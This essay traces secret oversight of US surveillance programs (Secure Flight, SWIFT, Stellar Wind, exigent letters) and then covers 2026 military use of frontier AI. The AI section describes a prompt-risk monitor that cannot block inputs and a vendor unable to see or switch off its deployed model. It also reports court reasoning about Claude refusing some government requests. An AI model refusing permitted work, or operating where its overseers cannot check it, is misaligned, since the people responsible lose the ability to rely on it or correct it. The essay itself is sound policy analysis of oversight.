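The TSA picked nine outsiders to study privacy in Secure Flight, its replacement for CAPPS II. They included the computer scientist Ed Felten, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and lawyers and advocates from the left and right. They received security clearances and signed nondisclosure agreements. Unlike a formal federal advisory committee, the group did not have to meet in public. Schneier worried, in *Secure Flight Privacy/IT Working Group*, that the government could prosecute him for revealing facts the public would otherwise never learn. He doubted that the TSA would release the group's findings.

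The TSA released the group's findings in September 2005, and they were harsh. The group wrote that the agency "has not articulated what the specific goals of Secure Flight are" (quoted in B2fxxx, *Felten on Secure Flight*, 2005). Members could not assess the effect on privacy because they did not know what personal information the system would collect or how it would move between databases. According to Schneier's *Secure Flight News* (2005), the group also saw no evidence that the TSA had compared competing products for matching names. Nor had the agency explained how it would weigh false positives against missed suspects, or written a full policy on who would oversee the system.

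The TSA may have withheld its plans or may not have had any. GAO's findings from the same period suggest that many of the plans were unfinished. The members' clearances let them read secret documents, but would not have helped them review plans the agency had not written.

The agency later took down its link to the report and posted a summary that included none of the findings, according to a message on the Interesting People mailing list. It suspended work on Secure Flight a few months after the report came out. GAO was making the same complaints, backed by conditions Congress had set, so the group probably deserves only part of the credit for the suspension.

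### Booz Allen and the SWIFT data

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. Soon after September 11, the Treasury began using subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and search them for terrorists' transactions. After SWIFT officials grew worried about abuse, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton began monitoring the searches. SWIFT's own staff also watched the searches and could stop any of them. Embedded evaluators at AI companies work similarly close to the activity they review, but without the same power to stop it.

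*The New York Times* revealed the program in June 2006, and the government cited Booz Allen's audits as evidence of the program's safeguards. European privacy regulators asked critics to document the firm's ties to the government. The ACLU and Privacy International's *Booz Allen Not An Independent Check On SWIFT Surveillance* (2006) argued that a prominent defense and intelligence contractor could not independently audit a program run by the Treasury and the CIA. Privacy International's *PI and ACLU show that SWIFT auditor has extensive ties* noted that Booz Allen's senior staff included a former CIA director and a former NSA director.

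Treasury and Booz Allen officials replied that they had found no broad abuse. One intelligence analyst had lost access to the program for improper searches, according to a *Times* article quoted in Captain's Quarters' *Swift Program Auditor Found No Abuses* (2006). In November a White House-appointed civil liberties board received a classified briefing, and several members said the controls impressed them.

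The improper search is some evidence that the checks worked. But the reply did not address the objection that a firm dependent on intelligence contracts had a reason to avoid embarrassing its customers. Outsiders could not tell whether this affected Booz Allen's audits, because the audits were secret.

Peter Schaar, who chaired the European regulators' group, wanted an outside auditor from Europe, and he largely got his way. The European Commission appointed a French judge to review the program in 2008, and a 2010 agreement let the European Union put its own overseer in the Treasury. A former SWIFT official and a former Treasury official later recommended the original controls as a model for other surveillance. In reply, emptywheel's *SWIFT* argued that overseers who share an office with the people they watch tend to cooperate with them.

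### Which conditions went with useful findings

| Review | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer could see | Who controlled publication | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire transfers, 1995 | Congress used its own office | Banks' and agencies' experts; no system existed yet | OTA | No public sign that the government built the system |
| Carnivore, 2000 | Justice Department | Source code, staff and a working copy | Justice Department, which had to explain its cuts | FBI later switched to commercial software |
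| In-Q-Tel, 2001 | CIA | The fund's strategy, structure and technology | Congress and the CIA received it first | Fund continued |
| Pentagon advisory committee, 2003–2004 | Defense secretary | Testimony and briefings | Pentagon, though an advocacy group posted it early | Congress did not adopt the rules |
| Secure Flight, 2005 | TSA | Limited test results | TSA, which later removed its link | TSA suspended the program |
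| SWIFT, from about 2003 | Joined after SWIFT raised concerns | The Treasury's searches | Audits stayed secret | One analyst removed; Europe later sent its own overseer |

Six reviews are too few to prove much, but the choice of reviewer seems to have mattered less than Schiller feared. The Justice Department and the TSA chose their reviewers and still received damaging reports. The questions reviewers were asked mattered more. The In-Q-Tel panel answered a business question because Congress had asked one, and the Carnivore reviewers reported the missing log in answer to the Justice Department's question about audit functions.

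Access mattered most when the fault was in the software. The Carnivore team could tell that a log was missing because it had a copy of the system, while the Secure Flight group could only list what it had not learned. OTA could identify a flaw in the idea itself without access to a system, before anyone had spent money on building one.

Publication let other experts check the reasoning, as the five computer scientists did with Carnivore. Booz Allen may have audited carefully, but outsiders could judge its audit only by the firm's reputation.

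Most reviewers also stopped work once they had reported. Smith and colleagues evaluated version 1.3.4 of Carnivore while the FBI was already testing version 2.0. They urged the government to continue independent evaluation until it released the source code. The contract gave the Justice Department 30 days after the final report to order more work, but no later evaluation became public.

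## Surveillance programs that ordinary overseers were not told about

The people who reviewed Carnivore and Secure Flight at least knew that those systems existed. In October 2001 President Bush started an NSA surveillance program that the White House hid from almost everyone whose job was to check the agency. The NSA's own inspector general did not learn of it for ten months. In 2003 an FBI office began getting phone records through an informal arrangement with three phone companies, which left overseers few legal documents to examine. Inspectors general exposed serious faults in both cases, but their full reports came seven to eight years after the collection began.

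### What the NSA collected

After September 11, Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, first used his existing powers more broadly. Analysts could trace a foreign suspect's calls to a number in the United States, but they could not see whom that number had called. Collecting an American's international calls or emails from a cable inside the country generally required an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that Congress created in 1978. Hayden told the White House that he could do no more without new authority.

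Bush gave it to him on October 4, 2001, in an order drafted by David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer. Bush signed 43 such orders by the end of 2006. The NSA called the program Stellar Wind, and the law that later required a review of it called it the President's Surveillance Program. In a classified report, the inspectors general of the Justice Department, Defense Department, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) described what the NSA collected:

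- the contents of international calls and emails, when the NSA had grounds to link one party to terrorism
- phone records in bulk, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said
- similar bulk records of internet messages

In December 2005, *The New York Times* disclosed the interception of calls and emails, and the administration then named that part of the program the Terrorist Surveillance Program. The government did not acknowledge the bulk collection until 2013.

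Analysts searched the records by "contact chaining." Suppose the NSA suspects the owner of a phone in Amman. An analyst types in the number, and the software lists every number in contact with it, including one in Detroit. It then lists the Detroit number's contacts. Analysts usually stopped after those two steps because they found longer chains unhelpful. If a number like the one in Detroit looked interesting, the NSA sent it to the FBI as a tip.

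The NSA estimated in 2006 that its analysts would see only one in four million of the phone records in its database. By that estimate, analysts looked at few people's calls, but the NSA still held everyone else's records. Each search started from a suspect, so the 2007 law requiring agencies to report data mining probably would not have covered this analysis.

The phone companies owned the cables and the billing records, so the NSA needed their help. Censors removed the companies' names from the released reports. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward with documents about a secret room where, he said, AT&T copied internet traffic for the NSA. That year Qwest's former chief executive said through his lawyer that the company had refused to hand over call records because the government offered no legal process. A company could therefore refuse to take part, but most of the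 government's own overseers could not object because they did not know about the program.

### Who knew

The White House decided who outside the operation could be given formal access to the program. Until May 2003, the only Justice Department officials outside the FBI with access were Attorney General John Ashcroft; James Baker, who represented the government before the surveillance court; and John Yoo, a deputy in the office that writes the department's legal opinions.

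Ashcroft approved the first order on the day he learned of the program. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later said that the approval mattered partly because it reassured the companies. Yoo wrote the first opinion defending the program four weeks after it started. He argued that the 1978 surveillance law could not limit the president's power to protect the country. He did not mention that the law let the president wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declared war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. Yoo's supervisor, Jay Bybee, could not correct these errors because he did not know about Yoo's work until he learned of it from the press.

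Joel Brenner, the NSA's inspector general, learned of the program in August 2002, after Hayden argued to the White House that he should be told. Brenner's office and its successors carried out ten reviews and three investigations and found no intentional misuse. In 2005, for example, they compared the phone numbers and email addresses that the NSA had approved for interception with those it was actually intercepting. They found some that analysts should have removed, some that nobody had added, and some with typing errors. But Brenner could not check the program's legal basis, because in December 2003 Addington refused to let him see the Justice Department's opinion, according to the NSA inspector general's draft report, which emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013) annotates.

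Even Baker was not originally told about the program. He discovered it when he noticed "strange, unattributed" language in an application to the surveillance court. He saw that NSA tips could end up in requests for ordinary warrants, which would then rest on evidence a judge might consider illegal. The administration told the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, about the program in January 2002, and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in May. Lamberth asked the government to point out any application that used the program's information, while Kollar-Kotelly wanted the information removed. At the White House, she could read a letter from Yoo on the program's legality but could not keep a copy. She remained the only sitting judge on the court who knew about the program until January 2006.

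Hayden briefed the four leaders of the intelligence committees on the program on October 25, 2001. He and his successor had given 49 briefings by January 2007, but only 17 of them came before the press reports. Hayden said that nobody at the briefings ever suggested stopping the program. This is limited evidence that Congress approved, because the few members who knew could not raise the matter in a public hearing or put it to a vote.

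The program did have a regular review. Before each renewal, the CIA, and later other intelligence offices, wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. The people who first wrote it did not know what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, supplied by the White House, recommending that the president continue the surveillance. If a CIA lawyer thought a draft made a weak case for renewal, he could ask the analysts for more threat information. No director refused to sign. The staff called these papers the "scary memos," according to the five offices' public summary, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

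### What happened when more lawyers looked

Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin to advise Ashcroft in his place. Philbin persuaded Addington to give Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over Bybee's job, access to the program. The two men soon found the gaps in Yoo's opinions. By early March 2004, they and James Comey, the deputy attorney general, had concluded that parts of the program had no legal support.

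Ashcroft was in intensive care. On the evening of March 10, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to his hospital room with the renewal order. Ashcroft told them that he shared the legal concerns and that Comey was in charge. Bush renewed the program the next day with Gonzales's approval instead of the Justice Department's. Several senior officials at the department and the FBI considered resigning, and on March 17 Bush agreed to change the program and stop the parts that the lawyers thought illegal. In July the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of email records under its supervision, and by January 2007 it was supervising the rest of the program too.

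Secrecy had therefore kept Yoo's mistakes from being found for about two years. The lawyers who found them had no new legal powers and only needed to read his opinions and learn how the program worked.

### The joint review

The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 required the five inspectors general to review the program. They had to cover how the program began and worked, what it produced, who had access to the legal opinions, and how the government dealt with private companies and the surveillance court. Congress did not ask them to decide whether the program had been legal.

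The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, including Hayden, Gonzales and FBI Director Robert Mueller. Addington, Ashcroft, Yoo, Card and former CIA director George Tenet declined or did not reply, and inspectors general generally could not force former officials to talk. The NSA Office of the Inspector General asked the White House for records of its meetings about the program but had received none by the time it finished. As a result, nobody established how Yoo came to advise the White House directly, or how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more lawyers. The White House had turned down Ashcroft's request to give his deputy and his chief of staff access to the program.

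The five offices reported to Congress on July 10, 2009. The Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate." He also found that no terrorism prosecutors had known of the program until mid-2004, so nobody qualified had checked whether defendants were entitled to see evidence from it. He recommended that the department consider re-examining old cases. The secrecy also made the program less useful, because too few working analysts at the CIA had access to make full use of the information.

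At first, the public got only the summary, which left out the bulk records. The government released a censored version of the full report in April 2015, after *The New York Times* sued, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. releases 6-year-old NSA surveillance report* (2015).

### How many tips were useful

The 2015 release included the FBI's figures on the NSA's tips. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement* (2009), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains these figures in detail. In January 2006, about 30 FBI analysts spent a week tracing what had happened to a random sample of the phone numbers and email addresses that the NSA had sent since October 2001. They counted a tip as significant only if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or recruit an informant, and found that 1.2 percent of the tips met this standard.

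A second study, requested by the surveillance court, covered every email address that the NSA sent from August 2004 to January 2006, none of which was significant. Press accounts of these studies differ. For example, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* dated the first study's tips to 2001–2004 and said that the second study concerned wiretaps. The periods and subjects above come from the inspector general's text.

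| Study | Tips covered | Significant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sample from October 2001 to December 2005 | 1.2 percent | About half had no known result |
| Second | All email addresses from August 2004 to January 2006 | None | Many investigations were still open |

In the first study, FBI headquarters had never passed on 28 percent of the sampled tips, and field offices had reported no results for another 22 percent. The analysts counted these as not significant. Leaving them out would roughly double the share of tips rated significant, to about 2.4 percent. The FBI rejected the idea of asking the field offices what had happened because the questions might have exposed the program.

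The false positive calculation predicts a low rate like this for any search for very rare people, though following links from a suspect should have done better than searching for a pattern. One reason it did not may be that many suspects shared phones. Agents in Seattle traced some calls from a suspicious foreign number to a shop that sold phone time to people without a line at home. A terrorist may have used the shop's phone, but so had people calling their relatives in America.

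The FBI did not tell most of its agents where the tips came from, so the agents could not judge how seriously to take them. One official said it was uncomfortable to keep hearing from field offices, "You're sending us garbage." Agents typically searched government and commercial databases for the person behind a number and sometimes interviewed the subscriber. The searches could turn up details about others in the household. The FBI generally kept the results even when it found no link to terrorism.

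### The case for the program

Hayden argued that the program filled a dangerous gap between foreign and domestic intelligence. He told senators in 2006 that it would almost certainly have located two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, before the attacks. He may be right, but as Jonas and Harper had argued, a search of commercial records might also have found both men.

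Hayden made a better argument about what the NSA did not find. In late 2001 officials feared that al-Qaeda had many cells inside the United States, and he believed the program helped show there were fewer. Such reassurance is useful to a government deciding where to send its agents, but a study that counts only identified terrorists, deportations and informants will miss this benefit.

Fine concluded that the program had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the agency had kept no systematic record of whether the information helped. Mueller, who wanted the FBI to follow every lead after September 11, said that a low share of useful tips was no reason to dismiss a program. His deputy, John Pistole, told senators that investigations might also keep plots from forming. Mueller's point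 is reasonable, since one tip that prevents a massacre would justify thousands of wasted interviews, but nobody could point to such a tip in the declassified record. Officials at several agencies kept citing the same few successes, and censors removed most of the details.

### Exigent letters

The FBI's Communications Analysis Unit, which handled many of the NSA's tips, also obtained phone records directly from companies. The FBI normally did this with a national security letter, a written demand it can issue without a judge if the records are relevant to an authorized national security investigation. Getting a letter approved took time, and from 2003 the unit instead used "exigent letters", which claimed that there was an emergency and that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for a subpoena.

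Usually there was no such request, and often there was no emergency. The unit sent more than 700 of these letters. Fine told a House committee in April 2010 that they contained false statements and got around the law on phone records.

Three phone companies had employees working inside the unit's office. An FBI analyst who wanted a suspect's calling history could walk over to a company employee's desk and ask for it. One senior official compared the arrangement to having a cash machine in the living room. Sometimes the analyst signed a letter that the company employee had written, but other requests were made only by email, phone call or sticky note. Company employees also gave "sneak peeks," in which they looked up a number and told the FBI whether its records were worth requesting.

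The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) describes a leak investigation in which an agent listed phone numbers belonging to reporters and media organizations. A company supplied records for seven of the numbers without a subpoena, and an FBI analyst put the records in a database. The FBI had targeted reporters for *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* in Indonesia, and FBI Director Robert Mueller apologized to the papers' editors in August 2008.

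No official order kept Fine out of this unit, but he had little reason to look there until Congress, in a law renewing the Patriot Act, required him to audit national security letters. His auditors came across the exigent letters during that audit. He reported them in March 2007, and the FBI banned them that month. He published a second report a year later, according to Criminal Justice Online's *Review of FBI use of Exigent Letters* (2010), and the full account in January 2010. By then he had also examined the FBI's first attempts to fix the problem, which included issuing national security letters after the fact to cover records it already had. He called these attempts seriously deficient, according to EPIC's *Inspector General Finds "Egregious Breakdown" in FBI Oversight* (2010).

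Caproni (2010), in *FBI's use of Exigent Letters*, testified accurately as the FBI's general counsel that one headquarters unit was responsible and that the practice ran from 2003 to 2006. But the unit supplied records to investigators elsewhere in the bureau, as it did in the reporters' case.

### What the delays cost

| | President's Surveillance Program | Exigent letters |
|---|---|---|
| Collection began | October 2001 | 2003 |
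| An inspector general learned of it | August 2002 | During the audit published in March 2007 |
| The public learned of it | December 2005, from the press | March 2007, from the inspector general |
| Full report | July 2009, in secret; censored release in 2015 | January 2010, with some cuts |
| Main changes | Bush stopped some activities in 2004; the surveillance court took over the rest by 2007 | FBI banned the letters in 2007 |
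| Officials | No criminal charges | No criminal charges |
| Phone companies | Legal immunity in 2008 | No known penalty |

The NSA deleted the records from one improper collection in 2004, so its inspector general could not establish how much it had taken. Other mistakes continued after the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records in 2006 and began supervising it. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been comparing phone records with an "alert list" on which most numbers did not meet the court's standard. The court had supervised the program for more than two years without knowing this. In March it barred the NSA from searching the records without the court's permission, except in emergencies.

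Few of the officials involved faced consequences. Gonzales, who had become attorney general, resigned in 2007 after disputes that included his testimony about the program. Fine later found that the testimony was misleading, though not deliberately so. The Senate had already confirmed Hayden as CIA director. The FBI's search for the person who told the press about the program helped lead to the prosecution of Thomas Drake, who was not the source.

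The phone companies faced a bigger risk, because customers had filed about 40 lawsuits, starting with one against AT&T in January 2006, and privacy laws allowed damages for each person affected. The FISA Amendments Act, which had ordered the inspectors general's review, also ended these cases. A judge had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written request saying that the president had authorized the surveillance and that it was lawful. The judge could check whether there was enough evidence for the certification, but the company was protected even if the government had been wrong about the law.

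Supporters of immunity said that the companies had trusted the government in an emergency and could not defend themselves without revealing secrets. Opponents replied that the suits were the best chance of getting a court to rule on the program. The supporters' argument is strong for the first weeks after September 11 but much weaker for 2004 or 2005, because by then the companies had had years to ask for a court order. The companies relied on assurances based on Ashcroft's same-day approval and a legal opinion that hardly anyone was allowed to read.

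A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the customers' cases in June 2009, five weeks before the inspectors general reported, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2012.

Congress passed no such immunity for exigent letters. Instead, while Fine was finishing his report, the FBI's lawyers argued that companies could legally have handed over some of the records voluntarily, without an emergency or any legal process. In January 2010 the Justice Department's legal opinions office, where Yoo had worked, agreed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued to see the opinion, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled that the department could keep it secret.

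## Who oversees frontier AI in secret use in 2026

Stellar Wind's overseers could not check the program because they did not know it existed. In 2026 it is public knowledge that the US military uses frontier AI, but the government keeps most of the details secret. Pentagon offices, inspectors general, GAO, Congress and the courts can check what the government does, though several of them have lost staff or leaders since January 2025. A lawsuit produced an unusually detailed public account of how the military runs a frontier model. The companies that build the models also use them internally, sometimes before anyone outside can, and evaluators invited by the companies do most of the checking there.

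### How a model reaches a classified network

Anthropic, which brought the lawsuit, makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that answers questions, writes software and can carry out tasks when connected to other programs. US defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. For a time Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*.

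The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement.

1. Anthropic trains a model and hands it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon had vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work.
2. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the model. They check its security, give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
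3. Once the Pentagon approves the model, it goes to work and stays fixed. Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what anyone types into it.
4. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the tests again.

Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. So only the Pentagon and its contractors could know what people were asking Claude to do.

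Some of them used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding and choosing targets. Suppose an officer wants to know whether a compound is still used to store ammunition. A model inside such a system could read 40 reports on the compound in a minute and answer yes, even if 39 of them are five years old and the newest records that the soldiers have left. The answer depends on how the model weighs the reports, and an officer with a hundred more compounds to check may never open them.

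### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave the public. The Pentagon's rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding each time. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

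In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its chatbot platform for unclassified work, and told Anthropic to drop every limit on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

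The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military fights. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, told the court that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had offered to make exceptions only if the Pentagon called the company in real time. A commander would not want to depend on such a call. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

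The earlier programs support Amodei's point about the law, since agencies could lawfully buy personal data that they could not have collected themselves. During Stellar Wind, the government treated the program as lawful on the basis of an opinion by John Yoo that almost nobody could read. A promise to do only what is lawful offers less protection when the government's interpretation of the law is secret.

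The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a Pentagon directive requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander may judge the situation, launch the weapon and let it choose its targets. The Pentagon can change the directive by itself, as long as it tells the defense committees within 30 days. In April 2026 there was no public evidence that the Pentagon was running any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

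The dispute worsened after Anthropic asked about the military's use of Claude. According to press reports, the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael later said he distrusted the company partly because one of its executives had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. The executive had raised the matter with a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Anthropic could not see users' prompts, so asking was one of the few ways it could learn whether they were following its rules.

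On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both dangerous and essential. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had meanwhile begun asking large defense contractors how much they relied on Claude, which suggests that it had no complete list of contractors using it.

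Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

### The two court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted the company a temporary order in March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, which had the other case, declined to suspend the second label, citing the war with Iran. The exclusion stayed in force. The two courts then reached opposite conclusions.

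| Question | Lin, August 27, 2026 | Appeals court, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defense purchasing | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Does the label fit Anthropic? | No: it covers adversaries who might sabotage a system | Yes: what the company does matters, not why |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It has no access to a model in use | It builds in restrictions, which had blocked tasks that government users wanted |
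| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company for public criticism | Over a contract term that the Pentagon saw as essential |
| Did the company get a fair chance to object? | No | Yes |

This account of the appeals court's reasoning comes from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). CCIA, an industry association, supported Anthropic in the case.

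Lin had good evidence about the Pentagon's motives. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for secret work while the same limits were in the contract. It justified the label with a four-page memo, then largely abandoned the memo's main claim, that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also pointed out that the law required the Pentagon to explain the risk to Congress and to conclude that no milder step would be enough. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not describe any milder steps he had considered.

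The appeals court had a reasonable point about interference. Lin described one episode in which the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had not been using Claude Gov. But Anthropic also shapes Claude Gov's behavior through training, so it too might refuse a request at a bad moment, even one the contract allows. The Pentagon's own tests could catch many such refusals beforehand, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would not be enough.

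Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought Congress had written the 2018 law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a security risk as soon as it is willing to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable. If the ruling stands, vendors will have a strong reason not to ask for limits. Neither court doubted that the Pentagon could have bought from another vendor, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

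On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

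Anthropic, like Palantir when it sued the Army, had the money and motive to go to court, and its suit revealed more than the Pentagon's own supervisors had published. Without the suit, the public might not know that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude.

### The switch to other vendors

OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, announced its own Pentagon deal shortly after Hegseth's order. Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts that OpenAI claimed to have obtained every safety term Anthropic wanted and more. Amodei told his staff that the agreed protections were "safety theater." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not easily check his claim or OpenAI's.

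In May the Pentagon signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use." Michael told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and that it had finished moving Maven months earlier. Michael called the earlier dependence on a single model a mistake.

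Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He gave no figures on how often each model was wrong, which overseers of a targeting system would most need to know.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the label. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 90 seconds. Many teams worked at once, and planners had probably prepared some targets in advance, so each officer had more than 90 seconds to decide. But the pace left little time to recheck old information.

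One strike hit a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that it killed about 120 children. The article described press reports, citing US officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He also said that a person makes the final decision.

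In an October letter to Trump, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, cited the strike, which they said killed 123 children, as an example of the misuse of AI. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reported that they also cited a near miss, in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified. The letter was mainly about Trump's reported use of Grok for advice on capturing Maduro. The representatives asked for a closed briefing by November 11 on vendors, safeguards and how the White House keeps records of what people ask AI systems.

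To find out whether a model contributed to the Minab strike, an investigator would need to know which reports the system held on the building, how old they were, whether a model summarized them, and what the officer who approved the strike saw on the screen. The National Archives tells agencies to keep records of AI use when they rely on it for decisions, but each agency judges when that applies. If the military did not save what Maven displayed that day, investigators may never learn whether a model contributed, as with the questions left open when Able Danger's data was deleted.

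The evidence does not show that AI caused the strike, since a targeting staff with old information can hit the wrong building without AI.

### The state of the government's overseers

The Pentagon picked an office in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI. GAO found that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That month, Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum and the war with Iran began.

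The department's senior AI official is its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, or CDAO. The Pentagon created the CDAO's office by merging four older organizations (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). The office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the undersecretary for research. The Congressional Research Service, in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), called this "an effective demotion." Supporters answered that the move would speed up the adoption of AI. It also put the office under Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the memo against the company. The office describes its approach as "taking calculated risks" to deliver technology quickly, so it is not well placed to slow anything down.

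Hegseth made deeper cuts to the office that oversees weapons testing. In May 2025 he ordered it to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. The office had 173 weapons programs on its list in 2025. Staff told the auditors that they were each now covering more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office lost access to some test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. It also lost some of the secure rooms that staff need for classified work. Defense News reported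 that only 15 of about 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks were on the office's list.

These were weapons programs in general. But a targeting system that includes a language model is hard to test, because slightly rewording a question can change the answer. Testing one takes unusual skills, and the office was losing experts.

Inspectors general wrote the fullest accounts of Trailblazer and Stellar Wind. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department, whose office had published its evaluation of the Pentagon's AI organization two months earlier. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons for such dismissals. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate anyone. The inspectors general's offices kept their legal powers and access to secrets, but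 their leaders now have reason to think that an unwelcome report could get them fired.

In the same month, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving one member, too few for a quorum. The board reviews counterterrorism programs and grew out of the White House board that looked into the SWIFT searches in 2006. One of the removed members, Ed Felten, had served on the Secure Flight Working Group. He and a colleague sued and won in May 2025, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

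GAO was in better shape. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) advised agencies in April to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases, and in June it published the audit of the testing office. GAO found seven empty posts but could not fill them itself.

### The bills in Congress

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had passed no law by April 2026 on the military's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. It had required a yearly report on autonomous weapons until 2029, but that report need not cover a model that picks out buildings for a human officer to approve, because such a model is not an autonomous weapon.

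In February some senators in both parties objected to how the Pentagon was treating Anthropic. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, accused the Pentagon of trying to force the company to hand over tools for spying on citizens. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, was calmer, saying the Pentagon could buy elsewhere.

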